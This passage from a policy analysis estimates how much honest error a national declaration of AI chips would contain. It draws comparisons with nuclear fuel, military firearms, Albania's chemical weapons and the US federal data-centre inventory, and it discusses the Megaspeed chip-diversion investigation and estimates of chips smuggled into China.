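The published figures also conflict. More than half of the imported processors were reportedly Blackwells, which leaves fewer than 68,000 older ones. If Nvidia found 86,000 processors altogether, at least 18,000 must have been Blackwells. But according to the summary of Bloomberg's report, Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centres. The counts may come from different dates or cover different places, or one may be wrong.

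Even the meaning of the 50,000 is uncertain. Stanciuc describes it as a shortfall in the number of chips that Nvidia told American officials its partners had *sold* to Megaspeed. If so, part of the problem could be in Nvidia's sales records, as when staff at a nuclear plant forget to record a delivery. A missing invoice would leave the same gap as missing chips but would require a very different investigation.

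Electricity offers a partial check on chip counts, somewhat as a reactor's graphite does on plutonium production. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary leased 18 megawatts of capacity from one landlord. If each processor needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 18 megawatts would run about 12,000 processors. Inspectors could add up the capacity at every site to estimate how many chips Megaspeed was able to use. This method would miss chips stored in boxes, because they use no power.

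The strongest evidence of diversion so far concerns 72 chips. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a server system containing 72 Blackwells had been installed at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, and identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, then traced the serial numbers to equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the Malaysian company and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Megaspeed says that Huang left in August 2025, before the shipment.

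Those 72 chips are about 0.1% of the gap, but they are more informative than the rest of it. Theft, storage or bad bookkeeping could equally well explain a total that is 50,000 short. Neither a rounding error nor storage in a warehouse can explain why a chip with a known serial number is in the wrong country, although investigators still have to establish who sent it there. Plutonium has no serial numbers, so nuclear inspectors rarely get evidence this specific.

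The American government confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed in November 2026. According to its statement, reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, and agents inspected it in person in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the same month. This makes the large November imports harder to explain, although Nvidia's partners also sell its chips.

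A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on a trade blacklist, so American companies now need a licence to sell them technology (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) noted that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any occurred. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

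By 3 December 2026 the landlord of the 18-megawatt site was moving to end its contract, Malaysiakini reported. Megaspeed had announced an audit to account for all its restricted processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit could settle the matter only if it listed each processor's serial number and location, so that someone independent could check them in person.

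## How accurate are official counts of separate objects?

Much of the gap in the American plutonium account came from measurement problems that do not apply to chips. Rifles, fuel rods and computer rooms are a closer comparison, because people count them one at a time. Such a count can go wrong in three ways: a listed item is missing, officials leave a whole holding off the list, or someone changes the definition of what belongs on it. In well-kept registers, losses of listed items are often far below 1%. Omissions and new definitions can cause much larger errors. For example, the U.S. government thought it had about 1,100 data centres in 2009, but had more than 12,000 on record by 2018.

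### Listed items that go missing

Nuclear power plants have lost track of used fuel, even though it comes in numbered assemblies, which are bundles of long metal rods, and is too radioactive for anyone to carry off. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005) named three plants that had reported missing fuel: Millstone in Connecticut in 2000, and Vermont Yankee and California's Humboldt Bay in 2004. Several other plants had lost track of fuel rods earlier.

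At Millstone, workers took two rods out of an assembly in the 1970s, and later records did not show where they were. The owner concluded that the rods had probably gone to a waste site by mistake, but nobody has found them. Vermont Yankee was missing two pieces of rod, which turned up in its own storage pool. In a pool with 2,000 assemblies of 50 rods each, or 100,000 rods, two missing rods would be an error of only 0.002%.

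The true error may be larger, because for years few people checked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American power plants, told its inspectors in November 2003 to ask more questions about fuel records. According to the NRC (2005), those questions exposed the gaps at Vermont Yankee and Humboldt Bay. Nuclear Engineering International reported that GAO also found that inspectors often could not confirm that containers listed as holding loose rods held them.

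The trouble at Millstone began when someone took a fuel assembly apart. A chip register could fail in the same way if it tracked servers, which often contain eight chips each. A technician might replace a faulty chip and send the old one away for repair without changing the server's entry. A loose chip is also much easier to steal than a used fuel rod.

The loss rate for firearms is better tested. The American armed forces own several million, each with a serial number. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that at least 1,900 were lost or stolen during the 2010s. If the forces owned three million, that is about 0.06% over the decade, or 0.006% a year. The AP warned that its figure was too low because some services had withheld data, but even five times as many losses would be only about 0.3% over the decade.

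A declaration would probably contain a smaller error than that, because staff can take known losses off the list. But soldiers keep rifles in guarded armouries and count them often, and a unit that loses one can expect an investigation. Serial numbers alone do not produce such a low rate. GAO found in 2009 that the Defense Department lacked complete records for about 87,000 of the 242,000 weapons it had bought for Afghan forces, or 36%. Staff could not provide serial numbers for about 46,000 of these. For the other 41,000, they had the numbers but no record of where the weapons had gone. Many may have reached the right people, but an inspector could not have checked.

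A large data centre is probably more like the armoury, because its chips can cost tens of thousands of dollars each and software can read the identifiers of installed chips over the network. Chips in boxes or moving through a chain of resellers are more like the Afghan weapons.

### A stock that nobody had declared

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives each country 30 days after joining to declare any chemical weapons it has. Albania was one of the first members, but officials did not find its stock, about 600 containers in a mountain bunker near Tirana, until late 2002. The containers held about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard. The former communist government had apparently acquired it in the 1970s, probably from China. Albania reported the stock in 2003 and finished destroying it in 2007 with foreign help.

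The error can't be expressed as a percentage of Albania's declared stock, which had been zero. It was about 0.02% of the roughly 70,000 tonnes that all members have declared. Routine inspections could not have found the bunker, because inspectors visit the sites that a country declares. The treaty also allows a member to demand an inspection elsewhere, but someone has to suspect a particular place first.

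A hidden stock can look the same as a forgotten one when it is found. In 2011 Libya's new government declared mustard-filled shells that Muammar Gaddafi's government had left out of its declaration, apparently on purpose. Albania's explanation is more convincing because its government reported its own discovery, had no evident use for the weapons and agreed to destroy them.

The Albanian case resembles a chip count only in part. Mustard can remain dangerous for decades, so a store that outlasts the government that bought it still matters, whereas a cluster of chips forgotten for 25 years would be almost worthless. A chip count is more likely to miss a cluster that belongs to a military or intelligence agency and that the officials writing the declaration don't know about. The Defense Department's secrecy about the plutonium in its weapons was a similar barrier in 1994.

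### How 1,100 data centres became 12,000

In February 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, ordered 24 of them to list their data centres because it wanted to close duplicate and outdated ones. Agencies therefore had some reason to leave out a site they wanted to keep, but they were not trying to deceive a foreign inspector.

GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2014) and the auditor's later reports trace what happened to the count. The last line comes from Nextgov's *GAO* (2020).

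| Date | Data centres | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Over 1,100 | Estimate before the new inventory |
| July 2010 | 2,094 | Rooms over 500 square feet that met strict reliability standards |
| December 2011 | 3,133 | Rooms of any size, estimated by OMB |
| July 2013 | 6,836 | Rooms of any size, from 22 of the 24 agencies |
| May 2014 | 9,658 | Rooms of any size, from all 24 agencies |
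| November 2015 | 10,584 | The same, including 3,125 closed sites |
| August 2016 | 9,995 | The same, including about 4,400 closed sites |
| August 2017 | 12,062 | Any room with one working server, including 5,805 closed sites |
| August 2018 | 12,166 | The same, including 6,250 closed sites |
| After June 2019 | 2,727 | Purpose-built, separate spaces only |

The largest figures include data centres that had already closed. By August 2018, agencies had closed more than half of the sites on record, which left 5,916. Even GAO's summaries are easy to misread. GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2019) put the number that agencies "operated" in August 2016 at 9,995, while GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2021) put it at 5,607. The higher figure includes closed sites, but a foreign inspector who found both numbers might reasonably ask why they differ by 4,388.

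### New definitions and late discoveries

The government's chief information officer attributed the rise mainly to a wider definition and better reporting. Agencies may also have built some new sites. Data Center Dynamics concluded that most of the added sites already existed but that nobody could say how many were new. No published figure divides the whole increase among these causes, but some of the yearly changes allow a partial split.

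The clearest example of a definition changing a total came in 2017. OMB had ruled the previous August that any room with at least one server providing a service was a data centre. According to GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2018), the count of data centres then rose by 2,067 in a year. Of these additions, 1,589 (77%) were telecommunications closets that the Treasury had put in a new category after talks with OMB. The other 478 sites, about 5% of the earlier total, could have been new, newly found or reclassified elsewhere.

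It is harder to tell how much of the earlier increase came from a change in definition and how much from undercounting. In 2010 agencies had told OMB about some smaller server rooms and closets, but OMB left them out of its total. In October 2011 it decided to count facilities of any size and estimated that there were 3,133. By May 2014 agencies had listed three times as many. The new definition explains why small rooms were counted, but not why OMB's estimate under that definition was so low. Agencies had never needed to track some of these rooms, so the new definition exposed gaps in their records.

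Between May 2014 and November 2015, four to five years after the first inventory, the total rose by nearly 10%, from 9,658 to 10,584. Some of the added sites may have been new, so 10% is not a pure error rate. But it is a cleaner measure of late discovery than the 41% rise from 2013 to 2014, because both totals cover the same 24 agencies and use much the same definition. The 2013 figure was missing two agencies, which could account for some or all of the earlier rise.

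The count also moved in ways that neither construction nor closures can explain. It fell from 2,094 in July 2010 to 1,590 in April 2011, although agencies had closed only 81 sites by the end of 2011. In 2015 a GAO official told Congress the total was 11,700, according to MeriTalk. SiliconANGLE's *Federal data center consolidation plan goes awry with 2,000 ‘forgotten’ facilities* (2015) reported that GAO had just learned of about 2,000 previously unreported sites. Within months, GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2016) gave a total of 10,584, about 1,100 lower. By August 2016 the total had fallen below 10,000. A list that keeps its closed sites should not get shorter, so agencies must have removed or reclassified some entries.

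In December 2016 the same official, David Powner, told a House committee that the number was "stabilizing" around 10,584, according to Nextgov's *The Government Finally May Have Found All Its Data Centers* (2016). Eight months later the total was 12,062. A few similar counts in a row can mean that officials have stopped looking or that the definition hasn't changed recently.

OMB then narrowed the definition in June 2019 to purpose-built, separate spaces. Nextgov reported that agencies no longer had to list about 2,000 facilities, some of them large and still running. By the time of GAO's 2021 report, agencies had dropped about 4,500 facilities from their inventories since May 2019. GAO objected that each omitted facility could give hackers a way in and recommended that agencies keep reporting them, but OMB did not act on the advice.

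The revised total of 2,727 was less than half of the 5,916 open sites recorded in 2018. Closures explain little of the fall, since agencies expected to close only 230 sites across the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The earlier widening of the definition had raised OMB's closure target. In 2011 its goal of closing 40% of all data centres meant closing 1,253. By 2014 the same percentage meant 3,766, even though OMB now exempted the most important sites. A treaty that required each country to give up a fixed share of its chips would be just as sensitive to how chips were defined.

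### Why the first inventory was incomplete

OMB gave agencies about five months to produce their final inventories. GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2011) checked them against the four kinds of information OMB had requested: software; hardware and how heavily agencies used it; buildings, energy and storage; and location. Of the 24 agencies, 23 submitted an inventory and one said the exercise did not apply to it. Only one inventory was complete in all four areas, and eight were not complete in any.

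Many of the 22 agencies whose inventories GAO found incomplete had listed a data centre but did not know how much electricity it used, so the finding does not mean that 22 agencies were hiding sites. GAO said that 14 agencies had not fully listed their data centres, but one of them, the Office of Personnel Management, had listed its data centres and left out the smaller server rooms and closets. Several officials told GAO that they had struggled to meet the deadlines.

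OMB had not required agencies to check their figures. Officials at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA confirmed that their agencies had not done so, and NASA and the health department said that some of their information was estimated. The Agriculture Department did interview staff and visit sites, and the Treasury did two rounds of checks. By 2014 each of these two departments listed more than 2,100 data centres, more than OMB had counted in the whole government in 2010. The wider definition was one reason for the increase, but checking submitted entries also does little to reveal rooms that were left off the list.

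The search tools could also miss servers. Route Fifty's *How did the government miscount a thousand data centers?* (2010) quoted a contractor who said that agencies might not put asset tags on servers costing less than $2,500. Manual counts could find untagged servers and those with no network address. One large agency thought it had 60 data centres but found 230 when it took an inventory of its equipment. It counted even a single server under a desk as a data centre, so the increase reflects both poor records and a very broad definition.

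Defense One's *GAO* (2014) reported that the Defense Department still had difficulty getting all its components to report their data. Sites with a single server, such as small research stations, remained largely unreported. In May 2014 the departments of Defense, Agriculture and the Treasury accounted for 70% of all listed data centres. An error in the instructions to one of them could therefore distort the national total by more than perfect counts at a dozen smaller agencies would correct it.

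OMB published no total for 2012, and outsiders could not tell when it had learned of the problem. When the much higher figure emerged in July 2013, Nextgov expected members of Congress to ask whether OMB had only recently discovered the error or had known and kept quiet (*OMB underestimates data center numbers*, 2013). Under an international agreement, the same delay in disclosing an honest mistake could arouse suspicion.

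In July 2011 OMB required each agency's chief information officer to sign a letter describing how the agency had checked its inventory and what the limitations were. A year later only three agencies had a complete inventory. GAO recorded that the 22 agencies with incomplete inventories had substantially filled the gaps by August 2015, five years after the first deadline.

Agencies reported their own totals, including the final count, and nobody outside the agencies ever fully tested them. GAO compared the inventories with other government records, but according to its reports from 2018 to 2023, its staff did not visit data centres to verify the counts. The programme's legal authority lapsed in October 2022, according to GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2023).

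### What carries over to chips

Officials would compile a first chip declaration in much the same way as the data-centre inventory. Many organisations would have to fill in the same form by a deadline, often without an earlier list to start from. A government would have less control over private companies and universities than OMB had over federal agencies. It seems unwise to expect a complete list on the first attempt.

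AI chips should be easier to count than the government's data centres. People can disagree about whether a closet with one server is a data centre, but a chip has a model name, a serial number and a manufacturer's record of its sale. An inspector can compare those sales records with the declaration to look for omissions. No manufacturer had a similar list of the government's server closets. Expensive chips also leave traces in company accounts, insurance policies and electricity bills.

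A large error in the number of sites can also reflect a much smaller error in computing power. In 2014 agencies classed only 242 of their 9,658 data centres as "core", meaning main sites they planned to keep. OMB had estimated in 2009 that the government had 150,000 servers. If officials had then found 7,000 closets with two servers each, the number of sites would have risen several times over but the number of servers by only 9%. This is only an illustration, because the actual closets may have held more servers and some of the facilities that OMB dropped in 2019 were large.

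A low loss rate for chips on a good register is therefore weak evidence of how many chips the register omits. Definitions matter most when a declaration gives only a number of units. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s and 300,000 weaker graphics cards, each with a twentieth of an H100's computing power. Including the cards would quadruple the number of chips but raise the total computing power by only 15%.

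## How much error should an honest count of AI chips contain?

No government has made a baseline declaration of its AI chips, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of how wrong an honest one would be. Proposals for chip agreements concentrate on how to check declared chips, which can only happen after someone has listed them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors use unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present, then compare a data centre's electricity use with what those chips should draw. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous on-site verification at declared clusters.

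A rough estimate suggests that the first declaration from a country with 10 million H100-equivalents would be about 540,000 too low, or 5%. Very clear instructions might cut the shortfall to 160,000, and vague ones could raise it above two million. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the estimate is more useful for ranking the causes of the shortfall than for predicting its size.

Ten million H100-equivalents is a large stock. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew 2.6 times in 2026, ten million would now be about a fifth of it.

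### Which chips count

An agreement has to say how powerful a chip must be before a country has to declare it. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers sold about 1.75 million AI chips in the first quarter of 2024, with the combined computing power of 925,000 H100s. A threshold of a quarter of an H100's power would have excluded 48% of those chips but only 17% of their computing power. Chips below that threshold probably make up a much smaller share of today's stock, because newer chips are far more powerful.

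Leaving out a weak chip is an error only if the agreement covers it. The difficult cases are chips whose status is unclear. Epoch AI sets sales of Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, to zero because so little information exists. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion in 2023, equal to 5–8% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing that year. Epoch AI also leaves out gaming cards, although some people use them for AI work, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

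These choices are reasonable for a researcher studying the market, but each would lower the total in a national declaration. For the country with 10 million chips, such choices might omit 0.2%, 1% or 4% of its computing power. These percentages are assumptions.

### Chips in boxes, in transit or without power

Companies now buy chips faster than they can switch them on. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as TechRadar reported. The company was short of powered buildings to put them in. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) described claims that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, some for sites with no electricity.

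*Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) gives the value of Amazon's unused servers. If a rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $3.5 million, $5 billion of servers contain roughly 100,000 chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents. One company's warehouses could therefore hold 2.5% of the imaginary country's stock.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, gives a better idea of the share of chips waiting for power. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 it had 852,000 H100-equivalents, of which 781,000 were installed, so about 8% were waiting. That share depends partly on Epoch AI's assumption that chips are installed about five weeks after purchase, and a longer delay would raise it. Worldwide, Epoch AI calculated that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million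 if it takes six.

Some idle chips haven't yet been sold to anyone who plans to use them. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, and server makers hold more chips while they assemble servers. In late 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. A form sent only to data centres would miss this stock.

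The error depends on how many chips are waiting and how many of those their holders omit. The estimate uses waiting shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, which the CoreWeave and worldwide figures roughly support. The omitted fractions of 5%, 20% and 50% are assumptions. Paired in order, these shares and fractions give undercounts of 25,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents.

### Failed, returned and scrapped chips

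Broken chips usually make the declared count too high. If a technician replaces a chip and registers the new one without deleting the old one, the list grows by one but the stock doesn't. If the technician records neither change, the total stays right but a serial number is wrong.

In 2024 Meta published a log of 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips interrupted the training 148 times, and faults in the chips' memory interrupted it another 72 times. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault in a year, or 6% without the memory faults. Restarting the machine fixes some faults, so technicians must remove fewer chips than this.

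If 2% of chips are removed each year and records lag by two weeks, the declaration would be too high by about 10,000 chips. The error would be about 50,000 with a 6% removal rate and a one-month lag, and about 225,000 with a 9% rate and a three-month lag. The 6% and 9% rates come from Meta's log, while the 2% rate and all three lags are assumptions.

Counting old chips that have since been scrapped would add little error. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, a total that still included them would have been only 8% too high. Growth in the total since then has probably reduced that error to about 3%.

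### Owners, landlords and tenants

A chip can belong to one company, sit in a second company's building and do work for a third. The arrangement can involve a fourth company, since Microsoft, according to Epoch AI, rents some computing power from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, and it defines ownership informally. For example, it attributes all of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, to Elon Musk's xAI, although outside investors own part of it.

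Counting rented chips twice, once for the operator and once for the tenant, could inflate a declaration considerably. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably used more than a million, and both rented nearly all of them. Together they used about 17% of the 16 million that may have been running worldwide. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by not counting tenants separately from the operators whose clusters they use.

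A count can also miss chips. OpenAI's published capacity probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips might add 25% to OpenAI's total, or about 425,000 H100-equivalents. If Microsoft assumed that OpenAI had reported them, neither company would report them.

Matching serial numbers should expose most duplicates, but it can't reveal a chip that no company reported because each expected another to do so. Suppose companies rent out half the country's chips. If 0.2%, 2% or 10% of those are still counted twice after matching, the declaration would be too high by 10,000, 100,000 or 500,000 chips. If 0.2%, 1% or 5% of the rented chips go unreported, it would be too low by 10,000, 50,000 or 250,000.

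### Small and classified holders

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a country where ownership is similarly concentrated, five good reports would cover most of the count. The owners of the other 29% include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, laboratories and ordinary businesses.

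Some of these holders have sizeable stocks. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, which would be 1.2% of the imaginary country's stock. It didn't explain how it had converted its chips into that unit, and the figure excluded chips used for other purposes.

The estimate uses three assumed cases, in which holders unknown to the government when it starts counting have 5%, 10% and 15% of the stock, and the government misses 2%, 10% and 30% of those holders' chips. The middle omission rate is similar to the late growth in the American data-centre inventory. The resulting undercounts are 10,000, 100,000 and 450,000 chips.

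The chips held by military and intelligence agencies are harder to estimate because the agencies publish little. An allowance of zero, 50,000 or 200,000 chips is a guess. It covers only chips unknown to the officials writing the declaration, since knowingly omitting chips would not be an honest error.

### Converting one chip into another

People can count the same chips in two ways. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI counts three million, because each Blackwell contains two pieces of silicon and Huang counted the pieces. Air Street Press also says it counts pieces of silicon, yet it counts 72 in a rack that has 144 by Huang's method.

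Chips with nearly the same name can differ too. Blackwells in Nvidia's large racks are rated 10% faster than Blackwells sold separately. If half the country's computing power came from these racks and officials used the lower rating for those chips, the total would be about 4.5% too low.

Experts also confuse chip counts with computing power. Epoch AI wrote that CoreWeave had 79,000 GPUs waiting for electricity, but its totals of 497,000 installed and 520,000 overall differ by only 23,000. The 79,000 figure probably describes computing power, since it is close to the 71,000 H100-equivalents between Epoch AI's two computing-power totals. The same mistake would be easy to make on a national form. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, with the computing power of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

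Conversion errors can go either way, so the estimate allows 20,000, 100,000 or 450,000 in each direction. The highest value comes from the rack example, and the other two are assumptions.

The H100-equivalent also measures only a chip's rated speed, so a declaration could be exact in H100-equivalents and still give a poor picture of what the chips can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

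### The date of the count

If a stock doubles every ten months, it grows by about 7% a month. A holder that reports last month's inventory will therefore be about 7% short, even if it counted every chip correctly.

The current rate is slightly faster. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. That is the growth of new sales, but if it stays steady the total stock eventually grows at the same rate:

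monthly growth = 2.5^(1/12) − 1 ≈ 7.9%

The imaginary country has 10 million H100-equivalents on the official date and had about 9.27 million a month earlier, so month-old records would omit 735,000. Week-old records would omit about 175,000, and two-day-old records about 50,000. Company accounts that close every quarter could be three months out of date and miss 20% of the chips, the same proportion as in Epoch AI's three-month installation delay.

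The right growth rate depends on the country. Chinese companies' stock of AI chips grew from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is 6.7% a month. Deliveries come in bursts, so a slip of a few days could matter more just after a large shipment.

### Adding up the errors

The table gives each error in thousands of H100-equivalents. "Measured" includes published estimates based on company data.

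| Cause | Declared total is | Low | Middle | High | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chips count | Too low | 20 | 100 | 400 | None | All values |
| Boxed, in transit, no power | Too low | 25 | 200 | 1,000 | Share waiting, roughly | Fraction omitted |
| Date of the count | Too low | 50 | 175 | 735 | Growth rate | Age of records |
| Failed and scrapped | Too high | 10 | 50 | 225 | Two higher fault rates | Low rate, delay in records |
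| Counted twice | Too high | 10 | 100 | 500 | None | Share rented, duplicates left |
| Counted by nobody | Too low | 10 | 50 | 250 | None | Share rented, fraction omitted |
| Small holders | Too low | 10 | 100 | 450 | Upper limit on their share | Share, fraction omitted |
| Classified holders | Too low | 0 | 50 | 200 | None | All values |
| Conversion | Either | 20 | 100 | 450 | Rack rating | Other values |

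The first three causes depend heavily on the government's instructions, and a form that is vague about boxed chips is likely to be vague about dates and chip models too. The estimate therefore uses the low values for all three together, then the middle values, then the high values.

The other six are more independent. If each has a 20% chance of taking its low value, a 60% chance of its middle value and a 20% chance of its high value, together they produce an average undercount of 65,000. Their combined standard deviation is about 340,000, so their total should fall within roughly 560,000 of that average nine times out of ten.

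| Instructions | Shared error | Average total error | Likely declaration (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very clear | −95,000 | −160,000 | 9.3 to 10.4 million |
| Ordinary | −475,000 | −540,000 | 8.9 to 10.0 million |
| Vague | −2,135,000 | −2,200,000 | 7.2 to 8.4 million |

The last row is probably too pessimistic because it can count the same missing chip twice. For example, a company might omit a chip both because it arrived only three weeks ago and because it is still in its box.

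Boxed chips and old records account for about four-fifths of the shared error, whether the instructions are ordinary or vague. Raising the boxed-chip error from its middle to its high value would add 800,000 chips to the undercount, and doing the same for the old-records error would add 560,000. Much of the 800,000 comes from a guess about the fraction of boxed chips that companies omit. Nobody has measured that fraction, but a trial count at a few companies could provide data.

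Random mistakes by individual companies would matter less because they would partly cancel out. If 1,000 companies held equal shares of the chips and each made an independent error of about 5%, the typical error in the national total would be only 0.16%. If five companies held 71% and 200 others shared the rest, it would be 1.6%, because the small companies' errors would be too small to offset a large company's.

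### How large is an error of half a million?

The 2.5% gap in the American plutonium account is a poor guide to the error in a chip count, because chips don't share plutonium's measurement problems and plutonium stocks never doubled in nine months. Applied to 10 million H100-equivalents, it gives a gap of 250,000. The estimate for ordinary instructions is about twice that, and the one for very clear instructions is lower.

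A large data centre is a more useful comparison. Colossus 1, which xAI rented to Anthropic in 2026, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 when Epoch AI listed it as the largest known AI data centre. It has since been overtaken by Colossus 2, which xAI planned to expand to about 1.4 million. An honest error of 540,000 could exceed the size of Colossus 1, and the error from vague instructions could exceed the planned size of Colossus 2.

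Most of the missing chips, however, would be in boxes, in recent deliveries or spread among many small holders. Someone would have to gather them, connect them and find several hundred megawatts of power before they could train a large model together. The comparison shows only how much a dishonest government might hide within the expected error.

The largest clusters are also growing faster than the stock. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If both trends continue, a 5% error in counting the stock will shrink relative to the largest cluster but keep growing in absolute terms.

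### Checking the total from outside

Outsiders can use sales, customs records, components and electricity to estimate how many chips a country should have. None of these methods is accurate enough to confirm an error of 5%.

Sales estimates divide a manufacturer's revenue by the average price of a chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the resulting 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the middle value. For a stock of 10 million chips, that would be roughly 6.7 to 15 million. Such a range could expose a declaration of 4 million as too low, but it couldn't show whether 9.5 million or 10 million was the correct count.

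The estimates for Nvidia are better. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million Blackwells shipped by October 2025, excluding China. Nvidia's figures were 4 million and 3 million. The model was only 2% low on the number of chips because its two errors nearly cancelled. It was 7% low on computing power because it undercounted Blackwells, which each have about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

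A sale also doesn't show where a chip ended up. Companies often put their data centres abroad, and Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker in another country. Epoch AI has instead used customs records to estimate location, and its *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Inspectors could also estimate chip production from the parts used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much advanced silicon, memory and packaging the main chip designers use, although parts that go into faulty or unsold chips would make the total too high.

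Inspectors can estimate the number of chips at a site well from its power capacity if they know which chips it contains. CoreWeave had 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated from the likely mix of chips that it held 781,000 H100-equivalents. Applying the ratio of chips to power at another large data centre gave 734,000, which is 6% lower. That is good agreement for an outside estimate, but the difference is still larger than the median error for the whole imaginary country.

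### China's official figures

Honest totals can differ widely when they measure different things, as China's official figures show. Officials put the country's computing capacity at 280 exaflops (280 billion billion calculations per second) at the end of 2024, including 90 exaflops for AI. By mid-2025, the official figure for AI alone was 788 exaflops.

Most of the almost ninefold jump in the country's reported AI capacity over six months appears to come from a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit calculations, which are less precise and much faster on AI chips. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so 788 exaflops equals roughly 800,000 H100s. Someone who read the earlier 90 exaflops as a 16-bit figure would get only 91,000.

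The official figure of 800,000 falls between Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese companies of 244,000 at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025. The comparison is only approximate, because the official figure covers computing centres in China while Epoch AI counts chips by owner. Lists of known clusters are narrower still, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data for China as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems and information about the rest is scarce.

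China's share of the world total also depends on the unit of measurement. Chinese companies owned 1.16 million H100-equivalents, about 6% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the same Epoch AI database, puts the share at around 11% when measured in gigawatts. The share is larger in gigawatts because Chinese-owned chips do less computing per watt.

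### Chips the government may not know about

Smuggled chips need a separate estimate because an honest government might not know about them, and the people who have them have good reason not to report them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in violation of American export controls through 2025, with a middle value of 660,000.

If a Chinese declaration had covered only the 1.16 million chips acquired legally or made at home, it would have omitted 20% of the true total at the low end of that range, 36% in the middle and 58% at the high end. All three shares are far larger than the 5% expected from ordinary mistakes. The declaration might have included some of the other chips, since selling them isn't illegal within China and owners may not hide them from their own government. But owners might still hesitate to put serial numbers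 on a list that American officials would read.

Epoch AI first added up the chips publicly alleged to have left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, make up 89% of that total. Epoch AI then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, which gave its estimate a middle value of 530,000.

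The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of diverted chips, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Halving the assumed rate would roughly double the estimate.

The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each probably sold, and gave about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both have wide ranges, and the two methods use some of the same cases.

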